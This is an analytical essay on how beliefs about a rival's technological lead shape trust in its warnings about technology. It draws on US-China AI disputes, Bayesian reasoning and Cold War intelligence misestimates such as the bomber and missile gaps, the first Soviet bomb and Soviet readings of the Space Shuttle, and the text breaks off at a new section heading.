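# How beliefs about a rival's technological lead affect trust in its warnings about technology

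## What a rival's warning asks others to believe

States learn about the dangers of new technologies partly from one another, and often from rivals. A rival government, or a company or scientist in a rival country, warns that a weapon, a pathogen or a kind of software could cause a disaster, and the state hearing the warning has to decide how much to believe. If it thinks the rival is ahead, it has one reason to believe the warning more and another to believe it less. A rival that is ahead has probably seen more of the technology and is better placed to know what can go wrong, but it also has more to gain if its competitors are frightened into slowing down.

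An exchange between the United States and China in September 2026 shows the difficulty. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and for continued limits on selling China the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), a spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied two days later by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times read the essay as a plan to contain China. Chinese officials were also warning about AI at the time. One of them, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and its critical information infrastructure. Beijing objected to Amodei and his proposals, not to the claim that AI is dangerous.

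### Terms

A *risk claim* is a statement by a state, company or scientist about how dangerous a technology is. It may be a warning or a reassurance. A *perceived lead* is the belief that a rival is ahead in a technology, whether or not it is.

Two qualities of the speaker matter to anyone weighing a risk claim. *Competence* is how likely the speaker is to know whether the danger is real, and *sincerity* is how likely the speaker is to say what it believes. A speaker can have either without the other. Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues made much the same distinction for courtroom testimony in *Can a Bayes’ Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*. They modelled a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information as independent, and the model fitted people's judgements of guilt well across two studies.

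An *interested claim* is one that benefits the speaker if others believe it. It may still be true, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns people about house fires.

The perceived lead should also be distinguished from the actual lead, because people may believe that the trailing country is ahead. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults which country was more advanced in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Of these, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Measurements of the models themselves mostly put the United States ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single capability index, finds that American developers have built every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with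 a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Even the actual lead can't be reduced to one number. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That sounds like a tie, but it can be consistent with a seven-month lead, since a small difference in score may take months to close. The gap can be much larger on particular skills. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. That assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber skills. Estimates also shift within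 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 estimate that openly downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind, and suggests that tighter American controls on computing power could widen the gap to nine months.

A listener's response to a rival's warning depends on the lead it believes the rival has. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that the belief that China is catching up or winning has survived a year of evaluations showing otherwise, partly because people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Such beliefs have consequences even when they are wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that adversaries who perceive a severe enough threat may take extreme preventive action, even if powerful AI never lets the United States dramatically shift the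 balance of power in its favour.

Hostility toward another state is distinct from beliefs about its technological lead. A state may be on bad terms with a rival it considers backward, and on good terms with an ally it considers far ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states that compete to build a dangerous technology and must trade safety against speed. Their model separates the capability gap between the states from enmity, meaning how much a state loses when its rival wins the race. In the limiting case where both states know the gap and the better performer is certain to win, the leader's level of safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 therefore halves the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.3.

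Hostility can even reverse the effect of a lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and less dangerous when it is low. These models cover how states race, not how they judge one another's statements, but they make it risky to assume that a lead affects trust in the same way between enemies as between friends.

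People also don't necessarily trust the country they think is ahead. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and respondents in 11 of them ranked China ahead of the United States on AI capability, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (2026). People trusted their own country's models most, then Japan's, with America's just behind. China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. The poll was about products, though, and people willing to use a country's chatbot may not believe its government about a danger.

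### Danger, belief and remedy

A listener can accept or reject three parts of a warning independently:

- that the danger exists;
- that the speaker believes it exists;
- that the remedy the speaker proposes is fair.

The dispute over Amodei's essay fits this split fairly well. Chinese officials already believed AI was dangerous, though they stressed dangers from foreign actors. The Global Times editorial attacked the essay's sincerity, treating its talk of global security as cover for "containment provisions". China also had good reason to find the remedy unfair, because chip restrictions would hurt China and preserve American companies' advantage.

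A speaker can also be sincere and wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller, working on the American atomic bomb, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged delay. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was improbable, so a listener could doubt the danger without doubting Teller's sincerity. A speaker can also exaggerate for gain, or not believe its own warning at all, and be right about the danger by luck. And a listener can accept both the danger and the speaker's good faith but refuse the remedy, as a poorer country might if a richer one asked it to give up a useful technology that the richer one had already exploited.

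Listeners can easily go wrong by letting their judgment of one part of a warning settle the others. They may infer from a self-serving remedy that the speaker is insincere, and from insincerity that there is no danger. A self-serving remedy is some evidence of insincerity, because an insincere speaker would choose a remedy that suits it, but a sincere speaker may do the same out of ordinary self-interest. Even if listeners could establish that the speaker was insincere, the warning would only be uninformative, and the technology might still be dangerous.

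### How far a warning should move a listener

Probability theory makes that last point exact. Let *p* be the listener's belief in the danger before the warning. Let *h* be the chance that this speaker would issue the warning if the danger were real, and *f* the chance that it would issue the same warning if the danger were not real. Bayes' rule then gives

**belief after the warning = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)**

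The rule calculates how often the danger is real in situations where the listener would hear this warning. The top of the fraction is the chance of a true alarm, and the bottom is that chance plus the chance of a false alarm.

The warning's effect depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*, the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. A speaker that would warn in either case has a ratio of 1, so its warning leaves the listener's estimate of the danger at *p*. "They would say that anyway" is therefore a good reason to ignore a warning, but it doesn't make the danger less likely.

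Suppose the listener initially thinks the danger is 20% likely, and consider three speakers. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any pair of states.

| Speaker, as the listener sees it | h | f | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader it thinks honest | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| A leader it suspects of wanting to keep its lead | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
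| A laggard it thinks less informed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 29% | 15% |

For the honest leader, the calculation is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. The suspected leader is just as likely to warn of a real danger, but the listener expects it to warn six times in ten even when there is no danger, because it may have a *lead-preserving motive*, a wish to use the warning to stop others from catching up. This raises the denominator to 0.66, so belief rises only to about 27%. The laggard has no such motive in this example, but it misses half of the real dangers and gives a false alarm three times in ten when there is no danger, so its warning raises belief to about 29%.

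In the last column, silence means that the speaker could have warned but did not. The rule then applies with 1 − *h* and 1 − *f* in place of *h* and *f*. The suspected leader's silence should change the listener's belief more than its warning does, because if a state that would gladly frighten its competitors says nothing, the danger may be small. An explicit reassurance is a separate claim and needs its own values of *h* and *f*, since a state that wants to keep selling or deploying a technology has a motive to call it safe.

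A slightly fuller version shows where *h* and *f* come from. Let *c* stand for competence, here the chance that the speaker judges the danger correctly, and *s* for sincerity, the chance that it says what it believes. Assume that an insincere speaker always warns. Then

**h = 1 − s·(1 − c)** and **f = 1 − s·c**

A wholly sincere leader that judges correctly nine times in ten has *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, like the honest leader in the table. If the listener thinks there is only an even chance that this leader is sincere, *h* rises slightly to 0.95 and *f* rises to 0.55, because an insincere leader warns whether or not the danger is real. The warning then raises belief from 20% to just 30%. A warning from a wholly sincere laggard that judges correctly only two times in three would raise it to 33%. For the leader's warning to raise belief more than the laggard's, the listener must put the chance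 that the leader is sincere above about 59%.

A perceived lead has no fixed effect on trust. It can raise *h*, because a state that is ahead is more likely to notice a real danger, but it can also raise *f*, because such a state has more reason to invent one. Whether the listener believes the warning more or less depends on which rises by the larger proportion.

How much a speaker's interest should count against them depends on who else gains. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tests this with a formal model of a listener who asks why a speaker is recommending something. The model's central step is "explaining away", in which a large commission accounts for the recommendation, so the listener no longer needs to suppose that the product is good. In the first experiment, 626 American adults judged recommendations of credit cards, houses or medical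 prescriptions. For the credit card, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to receive a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. Participants believed the advice less as the bonus grew, and the drop was smaller when they thought the adviser cared about them.

The second experiment, with 555 people, tied the two sides' rewards together. In the credit card case, the adviser and listener split the bonus. Bigger rewards now made people believe the advice more. A simple rule that subtracts the speaker's gain from its goodwill had explained the answers in the first experiment about as well as the full model did, but in the second it wrongly predicted that bigger rewards would make people believe the advice less. People were therefore doing more than discounting advice from anyone who stood to profit.

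A warning about a technology can involve both kinds of gain. If the danger would strike every country, both speaker and listener gain from a safer world. If the proposed remedy freezes the present ranking of countries, the leader gains at the listener's expense. This evidence suggests that a listener who sees mainly the shared danger will count the speaker's stake in the warning's favour, while one who sees mainly the ranking will discount the warning. However, findings about credit cards may not apply to national security. The second experiment also excluded 83 people who had not understood that the rewards were shared, and people who fail to see a shared interest are the ones it would be most useful to study in the case of rival states.

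A listener still needs some way to estimate *h* and *f*. *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility* (Hu and Ho, 2024) proposes that people judge a source's expertise and intentions on familiar topics, where both sides have some access to the truth, and apply that judgment to unfamiliar ones. A state can do the same with a rival's past statements. But a rival that is ahead will often be speaking about systems the listener has not built and cannot inspect. Its perceived lead makes the warning worth hearing but also hard to check, and words alone do little to help, because the rival can issue a false warning as easily as a true one.

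### Separating the lead from hostility

A state may reject a rival's warning for reasons unrelated to the rival's perceived lead. It may distrust everything the rival says, or it may dislike the remedy no matter who proposes it. The Korea Times reports, for example, that President Trump dismissed efforts to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" two days after Amodei, a fellow American, had called for a slowdown. Psychologists also describe reactive devaluation, the habit of valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it, which could be just as strong toward an adversary that is behind in technology as toward one that is ahead.

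To show that a rival's perceived lead affects trust in its warning, a study has to vary only that lead and hold the claim and the hostility constant. The cleanest way is an experiment that randomly assigns listeners to two groups. Both groups read the same warning, with the same remedy, from the same rival described in the same unfriendly terms. One group learns that the rival is two years ahead in the technology, and the other that it is two years behind. Random assignment also evens out prior belief in the danger, *p*, which affects the result as much as the speaker does. An experimenter could probably shift beliefs about who leads in AI this way, since a third of Americans told Pew they were not sure who was ahead.

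A rougher substitute is to study moments when a perceived lead changed suddenly but the rivalry continued. In the late 1950s, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four, but the Cold War went on. A historian could compare how Washington received similar Soviet statements about the dangers of missiles before and after that discovery. This would be close to the right comparison, provided that little else in the relationship had changed.

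That proviso is hard to meet because a perceived lead can itself create hostility. If news that a rival is ahead makes listeners fearful and hostile, and they distrust the rival as a result, then the lead still affects trust, but through hostility. To detect this, a study has to measure hostility both before and after listeners hear about the lead.

An experiment should also separately measure how people judge the rival's competence and sincerity, not just whether they believe the warning. In the example above, the listener's final belief in the warning is 27% when it comes from the suspected leader and 29% when it comes from the poorly informed laggard. An experiment that recorded only this belief would find almost no difference, and researchers might conclude that the perceived lead has no effect, although the listener doubted the leader's motives and the laggard's knowledge.

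## How states overestimate and underestimate rivals' technology

States often misjudge how advanced a rival is, so a state that hears a rival's warning may believe in a lead that doesn't exist. Governments hide their most important programmes, and foreign analysts have to fill the gaps with assumptions. They may assume that the rival will do what they would do, that it will do the worst it could, or that it is too backward to do much. These assumptions have produced counts that were many times too high and forecasts that predicted a rival's advances years too late.

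### Staged displays and the bomber gap

In the early 1950s American analysts had so few sources inside the Soviet Union that they prized military parades, where they could at least see the weapons. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history of this period, describes a 1955 air display in Moscow that featured a new heavy bomber, the Bison. The Soviets apparently flew the same ten aircraft past the reviewing stand repeatedly, in different formations. Observers thought at least 20 were in service and that the whole fleet, including aircraft under repair, might number 40.

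The trick worked partly because of *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that a rival reasons, plans and builds as one's own side does. American analysts expected Soviet engineers to follow the American path, first copying the B-29 bomber, then building something like the larger B-36, and then a jet like the B-52. They asked when the Soviet Union would have a big fleet of intercontinental bombers without asking whether it wanted one, so a handful of aircraft ahead of schedule looked to them like a crash programme. Soviet leaders never cared as much about heavy bombers as the West assumed. By the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on missiles, and they built fewer than 100 Bisons.

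The American estimates also leaned toward the worst case by design. In a joint estimate of March 1956, which the CIA history reprints, the analysts described Soviet "gross capabilities", meaning the probable maximum scale of an attack before any combat losses. They admitted that their evidence was incomplete and that they were relying on their own judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They also listed the possibility that the Soviet Union would concentrate on missiles instead. Readers who looked only at the numbers would have missed these qualifications.

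The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons, but photographs from U-2 spy plane flights in the summer of 1956 proved it wrong, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. Analysts took longer to lower their forecasts. In May 1957, CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the operational force at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, the other Soviet heavy bomber. The analysts had forecast about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for the middle of that year. They now doubted their forecast of about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960, but they preferred to gather evidence for several more months before replacing it.

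The president's son and aide later compared the next two annual estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. With his figures, the decline looks like this:

| When analysts made the estimate | Soviet heavy bombers in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Before May 1957 | about 800 |
| 1957 | 400–600 |
| 1958 | 100–200 |
| August 1960 | 135 |

The last figure comes from the joint estimate in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. It is also an estimate, and it includes tankers, as the 1958 figure does. But it agrees with the CIA history's account of the force over the longer run, and it suggests that the first forecast was about six times too high.

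### Boasts, budgets and the missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Americans began to worry less about Soviet bombers and more about Soviet missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised "the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". By June, CIA analysts had accepted the announcement as fact, according to a once-secret agency history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

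Khrushchev had reason to make this boast whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it should barely have changed anyone's estimate. The Americans believed it despite their hostility to the Soviet Union. That hostility may even have made the boast more believable, since it matched what they already feared. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that senior Soviet generals regarded the claims as bluff.

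In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies agreed a joint forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers, with a dissent from the Air Force. The CIA history sets both beside the number that analysts arrived at later, once they had studied the whole Soviet programme:

| | Later count | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
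| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union was testing a missile and inferred that it would deploy the missile in large numbers. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and decided to build only a few while working on a better one.

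Secrecy made this mistake hard to correct, because analysts could not prove that missiles were absent until they had photographed everywhere the missiles might be. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the rest. CIA analysts were more puzzled, because American contractors had told them what deploying missiles involved. By that standard, a large Soviet programme would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, which should have left traces. Comparison with the American side had caused the error about bombers, but here it helped to expose the error about missiles.

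The Army's intelligence chief disagreed with his colleagues in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. They had set the direct evidence aside as insufficient, but he argued that much of it weighed against a large force, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

The armed services also had money at stake. Bird and Bird observe that the most extreme figures came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from a large missile threat. In August 1960 it favoured a forecast of 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, favoured a forecast of 200, and the director of central intelligence favoured one of 400. The later count was 91. Self-interest explains the differences between the agencies fairly well, but it can't explain why even the Army and Navy, which had the most to gain from a small Soviet missile force, put it at more than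 twice its real size.

Claims outside government were even more alarming. In *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a former intelligence officer recalls American newspapers reporting that the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none. The officer also recalls that John Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in his presidential campaign.

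Satellite photographs gradually ended the argument over how many long-range missile launchers the Soviet Union had. In a 1961 memorandum published by the State Department, the agencies' estimates for the middle of that year ranged from "a few" to 125. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that in September they cut the joint estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still estimated about 50. Better evidence also improved the agencies' forecasts. They now expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, a range that includes the true figure, while the Air Force expected about 250.

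The same photographs showed that the Americans, who had overestimated the missiles that could hit the United States, had underestimated Moscow's interest in medium-range missiles, which could not. The analysts had been about right on the number of these missiles, at 250 to 300 launchers, but they admitted that Soviet planners apparently wanted more of them than they had supposed. Most of the launchers were within range of Europe.

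### Worst-case reasoning and the German bomb

During the Second World War, many scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, German leaders had decided against a crash programme by June 1942. Their physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and labour elsewhere.

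The article calls the American sprint mistaken but concedes that the scientists were right to urge it given the evidence they had. These judgments are compatible because a state can be right to prepare for a rival's lead that it thinks unlikely. For example, if the harm from a German bomb would have been a hundred times the cost of the American project, the project was worth starting even at a 2% chance that Germany would succeed.

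Worst-case reasoning becomes an error when people start to believe the case they are only preparing for. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief believed that at the start of that year the Soviet Union could have fired only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from its test facilities, but he thought it "prudent to assume", for planning purposes, that a first operational force already existed. A few months earlier Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, had also said "for planning purposes" when he told senators that the Soviet Union had perhaps ten operational missiles. Such qualifications are easily lost when a figure passes from a secret estimate into a hearing and then into a newspaper.

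When a state judges a rival's warnings, its own planning assumptions are weak evidence of what the rival knows. It may sensibly build defences against a force that the rival probably doesn't have, but it shouldn't assume that the rival has all the experience that running such a force would bring.

### Backwardness and the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years before American analysts expected it. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their forecasts:

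| Date of forecast | When analysts expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | the same |

The forecasts became more precise but less accurate over three years. The analysts gave little weight to their own earliest date, which Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* calls only "remotely possible".

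The analysts had used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb test in July 1945, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950. The analysts presented that date as the earliest possible. The first Soviet test came about four months before it, and almost four years before the date they thought most probable. The American timetable left out several Soviet advantages, including espionage, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

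The analysts were most confident in the geological evidence. Pre-war surveys had shown only poor ore on Soviet territory, the United States and Britain had bought up the best foreign uranium, and export controls kept equipment from Soviet buyers. Soviet ore was indeed poor, often containing just 1 or 2% uranium, compared with 50% or more in the richest ore elsewhere. But the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals that the West knew nothing about.

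The CIA received a report from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. The only use for calcium that pure was in extracting uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviet Union could have been making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. CIA analysts saw that this contradicted their estimate of Soviet uranium ore, but they kept the ore estimate.

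They explained away a second sign in much the same way. A report on the Soviet project as of July 1949, held by the National Security Archive, mentions a completed plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. The report says the Soviet Union might have built the plant before it had anything to extract, "as we did during the war".

Stereotypes of Soviet backwardness probably made these readings easier to accept. After the test, American scientists, officers and policymakers spread the blame for the failure widely and were reluctant to consider that Soviet science might be strong. It is hard to say how much of the error came from prejudice, because an analyst without a low opinion of Soviet scientists, working from the same survey of Soviet ore, might well have also forecast 1953 for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts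 that the United States was shocked again in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test.

Some officials hedged against the forecasts. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a system for detecting foreign tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". A temporary network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, although the analysts did not expect a test soon.

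### DeepSeek and American beliefs about China

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Commentators compared R1 to Sputnik. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that R1 showed "the race was very competitive" and that Trump was therefore right to lift rules on American companies.

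R1 surprised people who thought China was far behind, but it may not have departed much from the trend. Epoch AI puts the Chinese lag since 2023 at four to 14 months, which is consistent with a model only a few months behind the leaders in early 2025. A country that trails by months will also keep releasing models that match the leader's recent ones, and each can look like a leap to anyone who hasn't been following. However, Epoch AI's range includes R1 itself, so it doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted the release.

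The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, as it had once restricted the Soviet Union's access to uranium and equipment. In this episode, as with the Soviet bomb, it was tempting to judge a rival by the supplies it had been denied. The Bulletin's article does something like this when it dismisses warnings of an "AI gap" with China by pointing to American and allied dominance in chips, research and talent. But a rival may use poor inputs well or have sources that nobody has noticed, and the only sure way to find out is to test what it produces.

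Americans also overestimate China's technology, and some people profit when they do. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In the same years, companies selling AI to the military made similar appeals about Chinese spending and won large contracts. As with the Air Force in 1960, having something to gain from these claims doesn't prove that Altman or the companies disbelieved them.

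Transformer argues that much of the American view of China is mirror-imaging. Many people in Washington believe the two countries are racing to build AGI, but China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Nor has the Chinese government gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort would need. This absence resembles that of the construction workers in 1960, and it is stronger evidence than the plan, because a government can more easily leave its aims out of a document than hide a vast computing project. Still, the race is not purely an American invention, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

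Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, made the same complaint in September 2026, telling Global Times that Americans always assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". He was speaking to a state-run newspaper during a dispute over AI, so he had an interest in making the claim, but it fairly describes how analysts arrived at the bomber gap.

### Measuring the gap in 2026

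Outsiders can check a rival's AI models far better than they could check missiles in the 1950s, because Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. Estimates of the gap still differ. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports a gap of 2.7%, Epoch AI reports an average lag of seven months, and the newest estimate, from September 2026, is three to six months for openly downloadable models.

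Estimates of a rival's technological gap differ partly because they use different units, and the time a gap in scores represents depends on how fast scores are rising. If the best score on a test rises by 5% a year, a model that is 2.7% behind needs about six and a half months to catch up. If it rises by 30% a year, the same model needs about one month. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy, because a leader close to full marks has no room to pull ahead.

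The choice of task matters even more. In September 2026 Global Times quoted JPMorgan's view that recent Chinese releases, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were "close to the US capability frontier". But in the British and American institutes' simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed about 40% fewer steps than the best American models. Long tasks magnify small differences that a general test might barely show. If a task has 32 steps and each depends on the one before, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the task 38% of the time, while one that gets each step right 94% of the time will finish it 14% of the time.

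The measurements also cover different models. Some compare the best model from each country, while others compare open models with closed ones, which leaves out any Chinese model that cannot be downloaded. Public tests mostly miss what developers on either side have not yet released, so a staged display could still mislead a rival about those systems. The Bulletin's article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that faking them could push other countries to pursue capabilities that may be unachievable. Faking is harder when outsiders can run the model, so the risk is greatest for military systems and for unreleased models that a company only describes.

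People can also mean different things by "ahead". JPMorgan thought the United States still led in capability but China was competing hard on cost, openness and distribution. Capability is the relevant measure for judging who will first build a dangerous model, and the months of lag on difficult tasks are more useful for this than an average score. Price and openness also matter when estimating how many people will soon have access to such a model.

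With so many figures available, people can choose the one that suits their argument. Global Times cited the 2.7% gap in an article arguing that Americans want to slow AI down because their lead is shrinking. A seven-month lag would have supported that argument less well. An American company seeking tighter chip controls might also cite the small gap to show that the danger is close, while an official defending the existing controls might cite the large one to show that they work.

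### Which way the errors run

If listeners knew that states usually overestimate their rivals, they could correct for it. The American cases here don't establish this, because they include errors in both directions. Analysts overestimated Soviet bombers and ICBMs, and scientists overestimated the German bomb project. But analysts expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came and underestimated how many medium-range missiles the Soviets wanted, and the Soviet thermonuclear test also surprised Washington. Today, Americans who think China leads in AI are overestimating it on most measures, while those whom DeepSeek surprised had probably underestimated it.

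Historians have not chosen these cases at random either. People remember a false alarm if it had a name and figured in an election, as the missile gap did, and they remember an underestimate if it ended in an explosion. They forget less conspicuous mistakes of both kinds. Few people have heard of the misjudgment about medium-range missiles, which the agencies corrected in a secret document in the same month that they corrected the missile gap. Accurate reassurance is even easier to forget. Steury points out that the CIA office that missed the Soviet bomb also judged correctly, despite considerable opposition, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West.

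The government broke up that office in late 1950, and critics put its failure over the bomb first among their specific complaints. Analysts who had watched this would have had good reason to fear missing a threat more than inventing one, so later errors might be expected to be overestimates. The bomber and missile gaps came within the decade. The timing fits this explanation, but the secrecy and the assumptions described above could have caused both overestimates without any such fear.

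A listener can't infer much about the next error from the direction of past ones. In September 1961, having just cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs, American analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could feasibly add 100 or possibly 150 launchers a year from about 1963. An American estimate reposted by The Black Vault, a website for declassified documents, put the Soviet total at 1,527 in October 1972. The total had been 91 in mid-1963, so it grew by an average of about 155 a year, slightly more than the highest rate the analysts had thought feasible. Anyone who had concluded from the missile gap that warnings about Soviet missiles were always exaggerated would have been wrong within about ten years.

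## When a capable rival's stated purpose is taken for a cover story

A state can know what a rival is building and still misjudge its purpose. In the early 1970s the United States began work on the Space Shuttle, a reusable winged spacecraft that could land on a runway. The shuttle's specifications were public, and NASA, the American civilian space agency, said it was meant to make spaceflight cheap. Soviet engineers calculated that the shuttle would save no money, and several of them concluded that it was a weapon.

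NASA's account amounted to a reassurance, because a cheap cargo vehicle threatens nobody. The Soviet reasons for rejecting it ran roughly like this:

- The Americans are capable.
- The reason they give for the shuttle makes no sense.
- Capable states do not pursue senseless projects.
- So the Americans have another reason, and they are hiding it.

"Capable" here covers more than competence in judging a danger. It means that the rival plans well and rarely fools itself.

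A listener can treat a warning in the same way. Suppose a state that leads in some technology calls it too dangerous and offers to give up part of it. The listener may find this generous offer more suspicious than a selfish one, because they see no good reason for a capable state to surrender an advantage and decide that the offer hides a plan to gain a bigger one.

### Sixty flights a year

President Nixon announced the shuttle on 5 January 1972. The Defense Department would share the cost in exchange for using it to launch military satellites, according to Popular Science's *Why the Soviet space shuttle was left to rot*, and the news did not worry the Soviet Union at first. NASA expected to put cargo into orbit for $350 to $500 a kilogram, against $2,000 to $3,000 on the Atlas and Titan II rockets. But the Saturn V already cost about $500 a kilogram, so even if NASA's estimate was right,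 the shuttle would hardly improve on the cheapest existing rocket. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* takes these figures from a Soviet study.

Yuri Mozzhorin ran TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet institute for space research. In a 1995 interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, he recalled that American plans for the Space Shuttle had puzzled his staff. Existing American rockets carried less than 150 tons into orbit a year and brought nothing back. The shuttle was supposed to fly 60 times a year, carrying up 1,770 tons, about 12 times as much, and bringing back 820 tons. NASA promised to cut costs tenfold, but the institute's studies found no saving. Mozzhorin concluded that the programme "clearly had a focused military goal".

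Part of the puzzle probably came from how the tonnage was calculated. Sixty flights a year at the shuttle's maximum load of 29.5 tons make exactly 1,770 tons, so the figure looks like an upper limit rather than the weight of satellites anyone planned to launch. The shuttle never came close to that rate, flying just over 130 times between 1981 and 2011, or four to five times a year.

Mozzhorin's researchers looked for a military use that would fit the numbers. The load the shuttle could bring back, about 14 tons, struck them even more than the load it could carry up. They concluded the Americans meant to put experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into orbit, test them there, and return them to Earth for adjustment. Historians don't know exactly when the institute did this work, so they can't say how much it influenced the Soviet government.

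### Solving the riddle

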